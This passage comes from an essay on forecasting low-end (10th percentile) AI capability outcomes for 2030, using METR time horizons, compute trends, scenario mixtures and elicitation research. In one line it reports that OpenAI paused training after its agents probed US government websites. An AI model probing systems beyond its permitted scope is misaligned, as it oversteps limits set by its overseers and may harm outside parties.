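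In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Before joining the new results to the old series, a forecaster should compare the results of systems tested on both sets of tasks, to avoid mistaking the effect of the new tasks for a change in the rate of progress.

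The trend may also change as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems and compared this with the time humans take. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Their estimates of overall ability still track METR's published trend almost perfectly, and they don't dispute the exponential growth so far. But the longest tasks in their data take humans about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If it rises faster, steady gains in ability would produce slower growth in the horizon.

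### An example on the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no logarithm, because it already behaves like a logarithmic scale and its frontier has risen by roughly constant amounts. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. It estimates recent growth at about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before April 2024, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points. With 4.3 years left until the end of 2030, the projections are

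recent pace: 167 + 15 × 4.3 ≈ 232

earlier pace: 167 + 8 × 4.3 ≈ 201

The lower figure is a 10th percentile only for a forecaster who sees a 10% chance that growth will average less than 8 points a year. If she thinks a longer slowdown is more likely than that, her 10th percentile should be lower, though not below 167 unless she expects a rescoring.

An index of 201 would be 34 points above GPT-6 Astra. The frontier rose by about 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, so even the slow projection implies a further gain about four-fifths as large. At the launch rate of 5 points for each doubling of METR's time horizon, 34 points would equal about seven doublings and 65 points would equal thirteen. Extrapolating METR's data since 2019 and since 2023 gives similar figures of 8.6 and 13.0 doublings, respectively. This is only a rough check, since both measures draw on tests of many of the same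 models and the conversion rate may not hold at higher levels.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that an index value has little direct meaning for real work because the index combines many benchmarks on a scale that isn't tied to an outside quantity such as human time. We can reasonably infer that a system at 201 would do better than GPT-6 Astra on hard benchmarks of the same general kind, but not that it could do any particular job.

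Time horizons are easier to picture but cover a narrow range of work. METR (2026) reported in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually than for software tasks. At a doubling every 131 days, these tasks lag by about two years. The gap may be wider where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that AI systems designed new evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that systems manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. He found that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of that chart predicted. Four months is a short period, but a planner who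 cares about real work should start from such data where they exist and treat a projected benchmark horizon as too optimistic.

The largest projections in the table have no clear meaning, because it isn't obvious what a single task of 900 working years would be. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

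### Projecting a percentage

A percentage needs a different scale because it can't exceed 100. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 40% at the end of 2024 and 60% at the end of 2025. A straight line through those scores rises 20 points a year, reaching 100% at the end of 2027 and 160% at the end of 2030.

The usual remedy is to convert the score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), fit the line there and convert the result back. The odds of a correct answer rose from 0.67 (40 to 60) in 2024 to 1.5 (60 to 40) in 2025, a factor of 2.25. Five more years at that rate give odds of 1.5 × 2.25⁵, or about 86, which is a score of 98.9%. If the log-odds rise only half as fast, the odds multiply by 1.5 a year and reach 11.4 by the end of 2030, a score of 92%. The forecaster should calculate the prediction interval in log-odds too. Once converted back, it will extend further below the central forecast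 than above it, because scores can't exceed 100%.

The formula assumes a perfect score is possible. If about 4% of the problems have faulty answers, the practical maximum is 96%, and ln(p / (0.96 − p)) is the better scale.

The same method can be applied to METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian plot each system's log-odds of completing a task against its release date, for fixed task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. A forecaster could project the success rate on 16-hour tasks instead of the time horizon. The forecast would then stay within the range of existing tasks, although the success rate will stop being informative once it approaches 100%.

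### Which curve

A benchmark score that follows a straight line in log-odds follows an S-curve in percentages. The score levels off because the benchmark runs out of problems, even if the systems keep improving at the same rate. An S-curve in the time horizon would be much more significant, since the horizon has no built-in maximum.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to METR's data on 15 record-setting models, the last from November 2025. They put its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its logarithm. On their scale, a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-4 as for GPT-5, although it is nearly three times GPT-4's whole horizon, so the latest models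 dominate the comparison. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

The simple S-curve soon failed. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. On METR's old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 138 minutes that August, so the ceiling should be between three and five hours. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which it now puts at about 12 hours. Even the 7 hours on private tasks is above the ceiling.

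Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the training that teaches models to reason step by step before answering. Their inflection points are in November 2024 and June 2026, respectively. The team proved that a product of this kind can look exponential as long as new components keep arriving, and that it levels off after the last one. The model's projections stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flatten. The growth that METR reported in November counts against an early plateau, but a single update on a changed set of tasks can't rule one out. Ge and colleagues are still right that an exponential forecast assumes further breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning.

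METR objects to S-curves because growth shows no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, and METR notes that small changes in such data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but a weaker reason to assume there is none before 2030, because the early data would look the same if a ceiling were coming.

Growth could instead become faster than exponential. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. This might happen if better AI sped up AI research. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a finite date, but they expect obstacles to bend it into an S-shape long before then. In METR's 2025 paper, an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve or a straight line through the raw horizons.

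Later data support a wider range of forecasts. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves for ability over time to METR's newer results, and all four fitted about equally well. If the horizon grows exponentially, AI reaches 50% success on one-month tasks in September 2028 on average, with a 95% interval from March 2028 to May 2029. An accelerating curve gives November 2027, and a levelling-off curve almost never reaches that level.

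The 80% horizon adds another uncertainty, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. The exponential curve reaches one month at 80% success in February 2029 for a task of average difficulty for its length, but in October 2030 for a task picked at random, with an interval that runs to October 2031. So even if exponential growth continues uninterrupted, there is a real chance that the 80% horizon will not reach one month by the end of 2030. METR's staff replied that their method is closer to the random-task definition, yet their 80% horizon for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, compared with about 5 minutes in Moss's model. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got about twice METR's figures. Moss accepted that he had misdescribed METR's method and warned that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

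The 10th percentile depends much less on the probability of faster growth than on the probability of a plateau. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to an exponential curve and 30% to an accelerating one whose outcomes are all higher. Her 10th percentile is then the 14th percentile of the exponential curve, because 10% is one-seventh of 70%. If she instead gives 15% to a plateau whose outcomes are all lower than the exponential ones, her 10th percentile is two-thirds of the way up the plateau's distribution, and the slope of the exponential no longer affects it.

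## Estimating the chance and depth of a slowdown

A plateau with a 15% probability can determine the 10th percentile by itself, so a forecaster needs to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how much progress it would still allow. A mild slowdown could leave the 2030 frontier far ahead of today's, while a stall would leave it close to the floor, so they need separate probabilities.

### Money, chips and electricity

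Developers have improved AI largely by training it with more computing power, or compute. Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. The cost of that compute grew by a factor of 2.8 a year from 2015 to 2024, and the electrical power used for training grew by a factor of 2.3 a year from 2011 to 2025. Four more years at those rates would multiply the cost by about 60 and the power by about 28.

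Epoch AI argued in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that this growth is physically possible. By its estimate, which Hobbs and colleagues summarise, developers could train models by 2030 with 10,000 times the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Electricity would begin to limit growth around 2030, and other constraints would do so at about the same time or later. Training data would probably last too, partly because models can generate and check some of it themselves. But this is an estimate of what developers could do if somebody paid for it. It is evidence against a physical limit before 2030, but it doesn't help much in judging how likely investors are to lose patience.

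So far investment has been higher than expected. Hobbs and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs projection that the five highest-spending US companies would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026 combined. By mid-2026, four US technology companies were planning to spend about $725 billion in that year alone, according to Tom's Hardware.

Companies are borrowing heavily to do this, and lenders have become more selective. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an overview in a Hungarian business newspaper, puts AI-related debt issued in 2026 at more than $500 billion. In three months, the credit-risk premium rose by 5.57 percentage points for the data-centre company CoreWeave and by 1.78 points for Oracle. The newspaper also reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing infrastructure in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it to serve paying customers.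 The rest went to training, research, free users and other uses. If financing became scarce, a company would presumably protect its spending on paying customers, so a moderate cut in total spending could mean a severe cut in compute for new models.

Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that higher borrowing costs and a shortage of power have made building new data centres slower and more expensive. Demand was a lesser worry. One analyst told the outlet that customers are using the capacity companies build, unlike in the dot-com boom. Chip supply may also become less concentrated, since Amazon and Alphabet are trying to reduce their reliance on Nvidia.

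Compute would keep growing even if spending froze, because chips improve, so the same budget buys more compute each year, and companies keep using many of the chips they already own. Spending would have to fall substantially to stop that growth. This is possible in a financial crisis, but slower growth seems much more likely than none.

A more pessimistic assessment comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), for which Stanford University convenes an expert panel every five years. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the panel concluded that developers are running short of new high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel also found that AI's economic impact does not yet show up in macroeconomic data or company returns. Scaling is only one way of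 making progress, however, and the panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the panel's main findings that the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five if the current pace continues.

The field's record of predicting limits is also poor. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), which introduces a talk by the panel's chair, insiders underestimated how far developers could scale the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That mistake is a reason not to assign a high probability to a stall based only on the new warnings about data, though those warnings could still be right.

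### Returns to training and new algorithms

Compute could keep growing but yield smaller gains in capability. Researchers discovered scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, by studying past models, and these laws are not guaranteed to continue. Hobbs and colleagues mention signs that, by 2025, enlarging models was already producing weaker gains than developers had hoped for.

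Developers have responded with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers and so teaches it to reason step by step. The resulting gains seem to generalise less well than gains from training on more text, because the method works best on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The compute devoted to reinforcement learning could also grow very quickly at first because it started from a small base, but Hobbs and colleagues expected this growth to slow by 2026 as the amount used approached the total compute available for training.

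Results from 2026 don't show the plateau this argument might suggest. METR's November tests still found exponential growth in some capabilities. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that additional compute in the first stage of training still improves models, although more of the improvement now comes from later stages. However, the slow progress that Naam found in OpenAI's internal work could mean that training mainly improves performance on tasks that are easy to check. METR's time horizon would then keep rising while progress on messier work fell behind. A forecaster should therefore give diminishing returns more weight in a question about ordinary professional work than in one about METR's tasks.

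New algorithms are the other source of progress. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Researchers may have already found the easiest improvements, but more than four years without useful new ideas would break sharply with that record.

Algorithmic progress may depend on growing compute, because researchers often need large experiments to find out which ideas work. If it does, a compute shortage would also slow algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who treated the two as independent risks would underestimate the chance of a stall.

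### Pauses and legal limits

OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately slowed their work in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to Világgazdaság.

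Pauses this short barely affect a forecast for 2030. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a six-week delay removes about a fifth of a doubling, which makes the final horizon 13% shorter. A one-year delay removes 1.7 doublings and leaves the horizon at less than a third of what it would have been, which is a large reduction but far from a stall. The record at the end of 2030 would be close to today's only if a halt began soon and lasted for years.

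The pauses show that leading companies will interrupt training when they lose confidence in their safeguards, which it was reasonable to doubt before 2026. They also show how quickly development can resume. By early December, Zvi's *AI #197* was calling GPT 6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

A lasting halt would probably require law or an agreement between the main developers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for slower development and described what he thinks AI legislation should contain. OpenAI has proposed tracking its base models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to help pace development. The AI100 panel noted that frontier development is concentrated among a few US and Chinese organisations, so only a few would have to agree. But the panel also found little international consensus on governance. A pause by two US companies would not be enough,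 because a best-so-far measure rises if even one developer continues and an eligible tester publishes the result.

Public opposition may slow construction. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Companies can build elsewhere, though this takes more time and money, so such votes are better evidence for slower compute growth than for a complete stop.

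### How slower compute affects the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues offer a way to convert a compute slowdown into a capability forecast. Their model begins with two equations. Let Y be the 50% time horizon, C the compute used to train a model, E the compute used for research experiments, and A the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm with twice the A makes the same training compute go twice as far. The equations are

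Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

In the first equation, F is some function that turns effective compute, A × C, into a time horizon. The second equation comes from the economics of innovation. In it, λ is how strongly experimental compute speeds up algorithmic progress, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Both are positive.

The derivation uses growth rates, meaning proportional growth per year. Taking the logarithm of the first equation and differentiating with respect to time gives

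growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, this ratio rises and algorithmic progress speeds up. If A^β grows faster, the ratio falls and progress slows down. The growth rate therefore settles where the two keep pace, which happens when β × (growth of A) = λ × (growth of E), or

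growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of total research compute. C and E therefore grow at the same rate as the total, R, and

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates. With λ/β constant, ε must have been constant too, so F was a power law. If F remains a power law, the multiplier on R's growth stays the same. Halving compute growth then halves horizon growth, which lengthens the horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 14.

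Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant by comparing models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. On logarithmic scales, the relationship between training compute and time horizon was close to linear, with similar slopes for both families. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. This rose to 95% when they corrected for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data.

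Their estimate of ε is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long if the algorithms don't change. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two families, and the line levels off somewhat at the top. They don't consider the test decisive. Other models of AI progress could also have a constant ε, so even a perfectly straight line would not have confirmed the rest of their theory.

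The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, reported by *The Information* in September 2025, and assumes that the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps growing at its past rate. Under these projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. AI then completes one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the trend suggests, and with 80% success seven years later than the trend. The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon starts further behind, so more of its growth has to come after the slowdown.

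If the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, they found that AI systems would reach 50% success on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

These dates need updating before anyone uses them to forecast 2030. OpenAI has since revised its compute plan upward, but this shortens the delays only if it raises the growth rate of compute as well as the level. The starting point has also moved. In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, about 3.4 doublings short of one month (167 working hours). Even at 14 months per doubling, the 50% horizon would reach one month in spring 2030. The 80% horizon, starting from 3 hours and 6 minutes, would reach it in early 2033.

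The model also excludes the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, because it treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as an input and find that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, and AI systems could expand the supply of research labour much faster.

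Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR examined, is the best evidence for such feedback. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) argues that faster coding and debugging mostly move the bottleneck to computing clusters, power and data. The figures he cites fit this view, since Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain in researcher productivity while the pace of capability progress only doubled. However, staff estimates of their own productivity are unreliable, and the public version of METR's report omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even a twofold acceleration could offset a halving of compute growth, so a forecaster who expects the acceleration to last should make her slow case less severe.

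If compute stopped growing altogether, the size of the slowdown would depend on whether algorithmic progress relies on growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. If that rate continued without any growth in compute, the horizon would still double about every 14 or 15 months. In their model, however, algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, so it would gradually slow too. A freeze in compute could therefore cause either the kind of slowdown expected from halving compute growth or something close to a stall.

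### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues built scenarios for the OECD by reviewing research, consulting AI experts and using foresight methods such as mapping the forces that drive progress. They then extrapolated benchmark trends to make the scenarios more concrete, using information available up to October 2025. They also described each scenario with the OECD's nine capability indicators, which cover abilities such as language, creativity and physical manipulation on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level.

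| Scenario | How it could happen | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Existing methods reach fundamental limits, investment collapses or policy stops development | All nine indicators stay about the same. Software tasks of about 4 hours at 50% success. |
| Progress slows | Methods mature and lower returns discourage investment | Four indicators rise by one level, including language and problem solving. Software tasks of about 2 days at 50% success. |
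| Progress continues | Investment keeps growing, or new algorithms matter as much as those of the past decade | Many professional digital tasks that take a person a month, but weak learning after deployment. |
| Progress accelerates | Larger training runs and better algorithms combine with AI's own contributions to research | Performance that matches or exceeds people's on cognitive tasks. Robots still mostly lag behind people. |

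For the stall, they assumed that horizons would level off at twice their 2025 length. They compared this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed near 500 knots because faster flight was impractical. In the slow scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer. They compared this to antibiotic discoveries, which became rarer after the 1960s as researchers exhausted the existing methods.

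The team assigned no probabilities to the four scenarios because it considered the future of AI too uncertain. The experts it consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress, and the team judged that the evidence could not rule out any scenario. Omitting probabilities makes sense if the aim is to have governments consider all four. But a forecaster needs probabilities to find a 10th percentile, and she can be very uncertain and still think a stall less likely than a slowdown.

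Some of the paper's arguments help set those weights. Its arguments against a stall are that past innovation makes at least some new advances likely, and that even disappointing returns from larger models should bring some improvement. Its case against the slow scenario is weaker because it relies mainly on heavy investment and specialised training, both of which could continue while progress slows.

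The software figures are already out of date. METR's May 2026 result, a time horizon of at least 16 hours, was at least four times the 4 hours in the OECD's stall scenario. It also matched the slow scenario's two days about four years early, if a day means eight working hours. The rest of the stall scenario, such as its limited robots and poor social skills, could still prove right. But a forecaster who uses the time horizon should put the stall at today's lower bound of 16 hours instead of 4.

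### A worked mixture

A mixture combines several possible courses of events, each with its own probability, into one distribution. The example below uses the 50% horizon and treats METR's "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16. From the beginning of May 2026 to the end of 2030 is 56 months, so a doubling time of d months gives a final horizon of

16 × 2^(56/d) hours

The doubling times of 7 and 4 months are close to METR's estimates from data since 2019 and since 2023, respectively. Whitfill's model predicts a 14-month doubling time if compute growth halves from the older pace. All the weights are illustrative.

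| Course of events | Doublings | 50% horizon at the end of 2030 | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 0 | 16 hours | 8% | 8% |
| Doubling every 14 months | 4 | 256 hours | 20% | 28% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 8 | 4,096 hours | 40% | 68% |
| Doubling every 4 months | 14 | 262,144 hours | 32% | 100% |

The forecaster might have reached the first two weights as follows. She sees a 15% chance that compute growth will soon nearly stop. She thinks algorithmic progress would also stop in a third of those cases, which gives the stall 5 percentage points, and continue in the rest, which gives the 14-month case 10. She then adds 3 points to the stall for a lasting halt to development and 10 to the 14-month case for futures in which compute growth halves.

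To find a quantile, we go down the running total until it reaches the required share. It passes 10% in the second row, so her 10th percentile is 256 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. Her median is 4,096 hours, or about two years of work, and her 90th percentile is 262,144 hours, or about 131 years.

Suppose a serious accident in 2027 makes a lasting halt seem more likely, though the record is still 16 hours. The forecaster raises the probability of a halt from 3% to 7% and takes the four points from the 7-month case. The weights become 12%, 20%, 36% and 32%, with running totals of 12%, 32%, 68% and 100%, so her 10th percentile drops to 16 hours, a sixteenth of its previous value. Her median and 90th percentile don't change.

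The 10th percentile drops because the probability of a stall rose from just under 10% to above it. The median is still in the 7-month case, which ran from 28% to 68% of the distribution and now runs from 32% to 68%. The 90th percentile doesn't change because it lies in the 4-month case, and probability moved only between two lower outcomes. Reducing the probability of a stall from 8% to 4% would not have changed the 10th percentile, because both values are below 10%.

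Part of this jump comes from reducing each course of events to a single number. A more realistic version spreads each one evenly over a range of doublings: 0 to 1 for the stall, 2 to 6 for the 14-month case, 6 to 10 for the 7-month case and 10 to 18 for the 4-month case. The four-point change then lowers the 10th percentile by two-thirds, from about 84 hours to 29, and the median by 13%, from about 4,700 hours to 4,100. The 90th percentile stays the same.

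The 10th percentile is still much more sensitive, for two reasons. All four points move from above it to below it, whereas more than half of them were already below the median. There is also little probability between a stall and a slowdown, so the 10th percentile has to fall further before only 10% is below it again. For a small change, a quantile moves by roughly the probability that crosses it divided by the density of outcomes around it, and that density is often low in the tails.

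The 10th percentile depends on the depth of the slowdown as well as its chance. In the original table, if the horizon in the slow case doubles every 28 months instead of every 14, it ends at 64 hours, and so does the 10th percentile. The other two quantiles don't change. A later slowdown would have a smaller effect. If the horizon keeps doubling every 7 months until the end of 2027 and every 14 months after that, it reaches about 690 hours.

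Lengthening the doubling times in the other cases leaves the 10th percentile at 256 hours. Changing the 7-month doubling time to 8 months halves the median to 2,048 hours, and changing the 4-month doubling time to 5 months lowers the 90th percentile to about 38,000 hours. Much of the debate about whether AI will accelerate AI research is therefore irrelevant to a low estimate, except where it affects the probability or depth assigned to the slow cases.

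A forecaster who puts the chance of a stall near 10% should publish that chance alongside her 10th percentile. Two people who put it at 9% and 11% would publish 10th percentiles of 256 hours and 16 hours, and without the stall probabilities, readers would think they disagreed deeply about AI.

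## Asking forecasters for a 10th percentile

Most forecasters don't keep a table of weighted scenarios, but they can still give a 10th percentile when asked. People who are asked for that value directly tend to place it too close to their best guess, so outcomes fall below it more than one time in ten. Organisers can reduce this error by changing the form of the question and testing the first answer, although most of the evidence comes from questions about temperatures, populations and historical dates rather than AI.

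### Why people's ranges are too narrow

Psychologists usually study this problem by asking people for two numbers between which they are 90% sure the true value lies, then counting how often it does. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv) reports that such intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time. If the misses are split evenly above and below the interval, about 25% of true values fall below the lower number, when only 5% should.

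Experts seem to have the same problem. McKenzie and colleagues asked IT professionals and UC San Diego students for intervals about the IT industry and the university. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the true value about as often as the non-experts' intervals did. AI researchers may therefore give better medians than other people without giving better 10th percentiles.

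In *AI forecasting retrospective*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) analysed the 90% intervals that readers of his website gave for 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question asked what share of the participants in a programming contest the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat. No single answer lay inside more than half of the intervals, so at least half of the readers will be wrong whatever happens, though anyone could have made sure of being right by answering "0 to 100%". A miss on one question proves little about any particular reader, because even a calibrated person misses one time in ten. But Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions. He didn't separate the low limits from the high ones, so his results don't show how often the outcome will fall below readers' low limits.

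Forecasters can give intervals that are too narrow even without wishful thinking. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) suggests that people recall a few similar cases and assume that all cases vary as much as those few. Someone estimating the population of Burma might think of four other Asian countries. The middle half of such a small sample tends to be narrower than the middle half of all Asian countries, and often lies too high or too low. With four remembered cases, an interval meant to contain 50% of values contains about 34%. In a simulation with 188 countries and samples of three, intervals meant to contain every value contained only half of them.

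The same reasoning applies to a 10th percentile. Suppose a forecaster remembers how fast n comparable technologies advanced and uses the slowest as her low estimate. If the new technology is equally likely to rank anywhere among all n + 1, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the slowest. That chance is 20% with four cases and 10% with nine. Few people can recall nine good comparisons for AI, so her low estimate should usually be below the slowest case she remembers.

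### Four ways to ask

The most direct format is to ask for the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below. This takes one question and avoids asking for a whole range at once, which seems to make people more overconfident. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes a 2004 study in which Soll and Klayman asked some people for a single 80% interval and others for separate lower and upper limits, each with 90% confidence. Separate limits reduced overconfidence, perhaps because people looked for evidence twice. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author cite results from a study with this design, in which 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave a range and 57% when they gave two limits. Even with two limits, 43% of outcomes fell outside the intervals, when only 20% should have.

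An organiser can instead fix several values and ask for the chance of falling below each. For the 80% time horizon, she might ask about 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours and interpolate between the answers. People seem to be better at judging probabilities than at producing limits. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999), as described by Hansson and colleagues, found that people's probabilities for statements such as "Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants" were often fairly realistic, but their intervals for the same kind of quantity were extremely overconfident. In such studies, intervals that people consider 100% certain often contain only about 40% of the true values.

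The 1999 comparison had a weakness, because its probability questions concerned one tail and its intervals concerned two. Hansson and colleagues therefore had 20 students each produce 120 intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. Another 20 students judged the probability that each of those intervals was correct. As predicted, overconfidence was severe in the first group and nearly absent in the second. *Subjective probability intervals* (2004) reports two experiments by Winman, Hansson and Juslin with the same result.

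The small-sample explanation accounts for this difference. A range estimated from a small sample is usually too narrow, but a share estimated from one is not systematically too high or too low. For example, if one of four remembered countries has fewer than 10 million people, 25% is an unbiased estimate of the share of all countries that do.

The drawback of fixed values is that they hint at which results the organiser takes seriously. A list from 4 to 32 hours suggests that she takes a weak result seriously, while a list from 100 to 1,000 hours suggests that she doesn't. Bouchard's complaint that LEAP's slow scenario could anchor respondents applies here too.

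In a third format, forecasters give the chance that the true value falls in each of several intervals covering the whole range, with the chances adding up to 100%. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) tested this in three experiments in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*. They turned each person's chances into a 90% interval by starting with the most probable interval and adding its neighbours until the total reached 90%. The table gives the share of 90% intervals that contained the true value.

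| Participants | Quantity | Asked for a 90% interval | Asked for 5th and 95th percentiles | Asked for the chance of every interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 people in Pittsburgh | Local high temperature in a month's time | 73.8% | 73.8% | 88.4% |
| 116 US internet users | Washington's high temperature in a month's time | 29.2% | – | 73.9% |
| 334 people in Pittsburgh | Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54.3% | – | 76.9% |

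In the first experiment, everyone used all three formats in random order. In the second, each person used only one, and in the third, people switched formats halfway through 16 questions. Assigning a probability to every interval did best in all three experiments, probably because it made people consider values they would otherwise have ignored. But it came close to 90% only in the first experiment, where the temperatures all fell between 67°F and 73°F. The 103 answers were therefore to almost the same question, and a cold spell could have produced a very different result. The first experiment also showed no advantage in asking for two percentiles separately, which conflicts with Soll and Klayman's result.

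Finer intervals also produced narrower forecasts in the second experiment. People who saw 20 intervals instead of 10 gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average instead of 4.2, but those 6.4 intervals covered a smaller range of temperatures. For a time horizon, intervals of one doubling each seem sensible, such as 3 to 6 hours and 6 to 12 hours.

This format also widened the intervals people gave afterward. People who had just assigned chances to every decade went on to give ordinary 90% intervals that were 20.8 years wide, compared with 15.6 years for people who began with ordinary intervals. In an earlier method by Winman and colleagues, people estimated the probability of a given interval, which was then widened or narrowed until their estimate matched the target. The final intervals were better, but people returned to their old habits when they next produced an interval unaided.

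In the fourth format, the forecaster draws the whole distribution, for example by stacking chips over the possible values. The drawing shows whether she expects one cluster of outcomes or two, such as a stall and steady growth. But it is imprecise at both ends, because few chips go there. If she has 20 chips, each represents 5%, so her 10th percentile depends on where she puts the lowest two. Software can fit a smooth curve to the chips, though the low end may then reflect the curve's formula more than her beliefs.

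For a short survey, three or four fixed values near the low end are probably the best choice, as long as the organiser also asks for the 10th percentile directly and compares the answers. An interview leaves time to go through every interval first.

Organisers could also keep the question as it is and correct the answers, for instance by lowering every 10th percentile by one doubling. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) cites the psychologist Jonathan Baron as thinking that no mathematical correction works consistently, although changing how people think about the question might help a lot. With AI, a forecaster can also give too narrow a range around a median that is too low. Her upper limit would then be far too low, but her 10th percentile might be about right, and lowering it would make it worse.

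### The procedure in order

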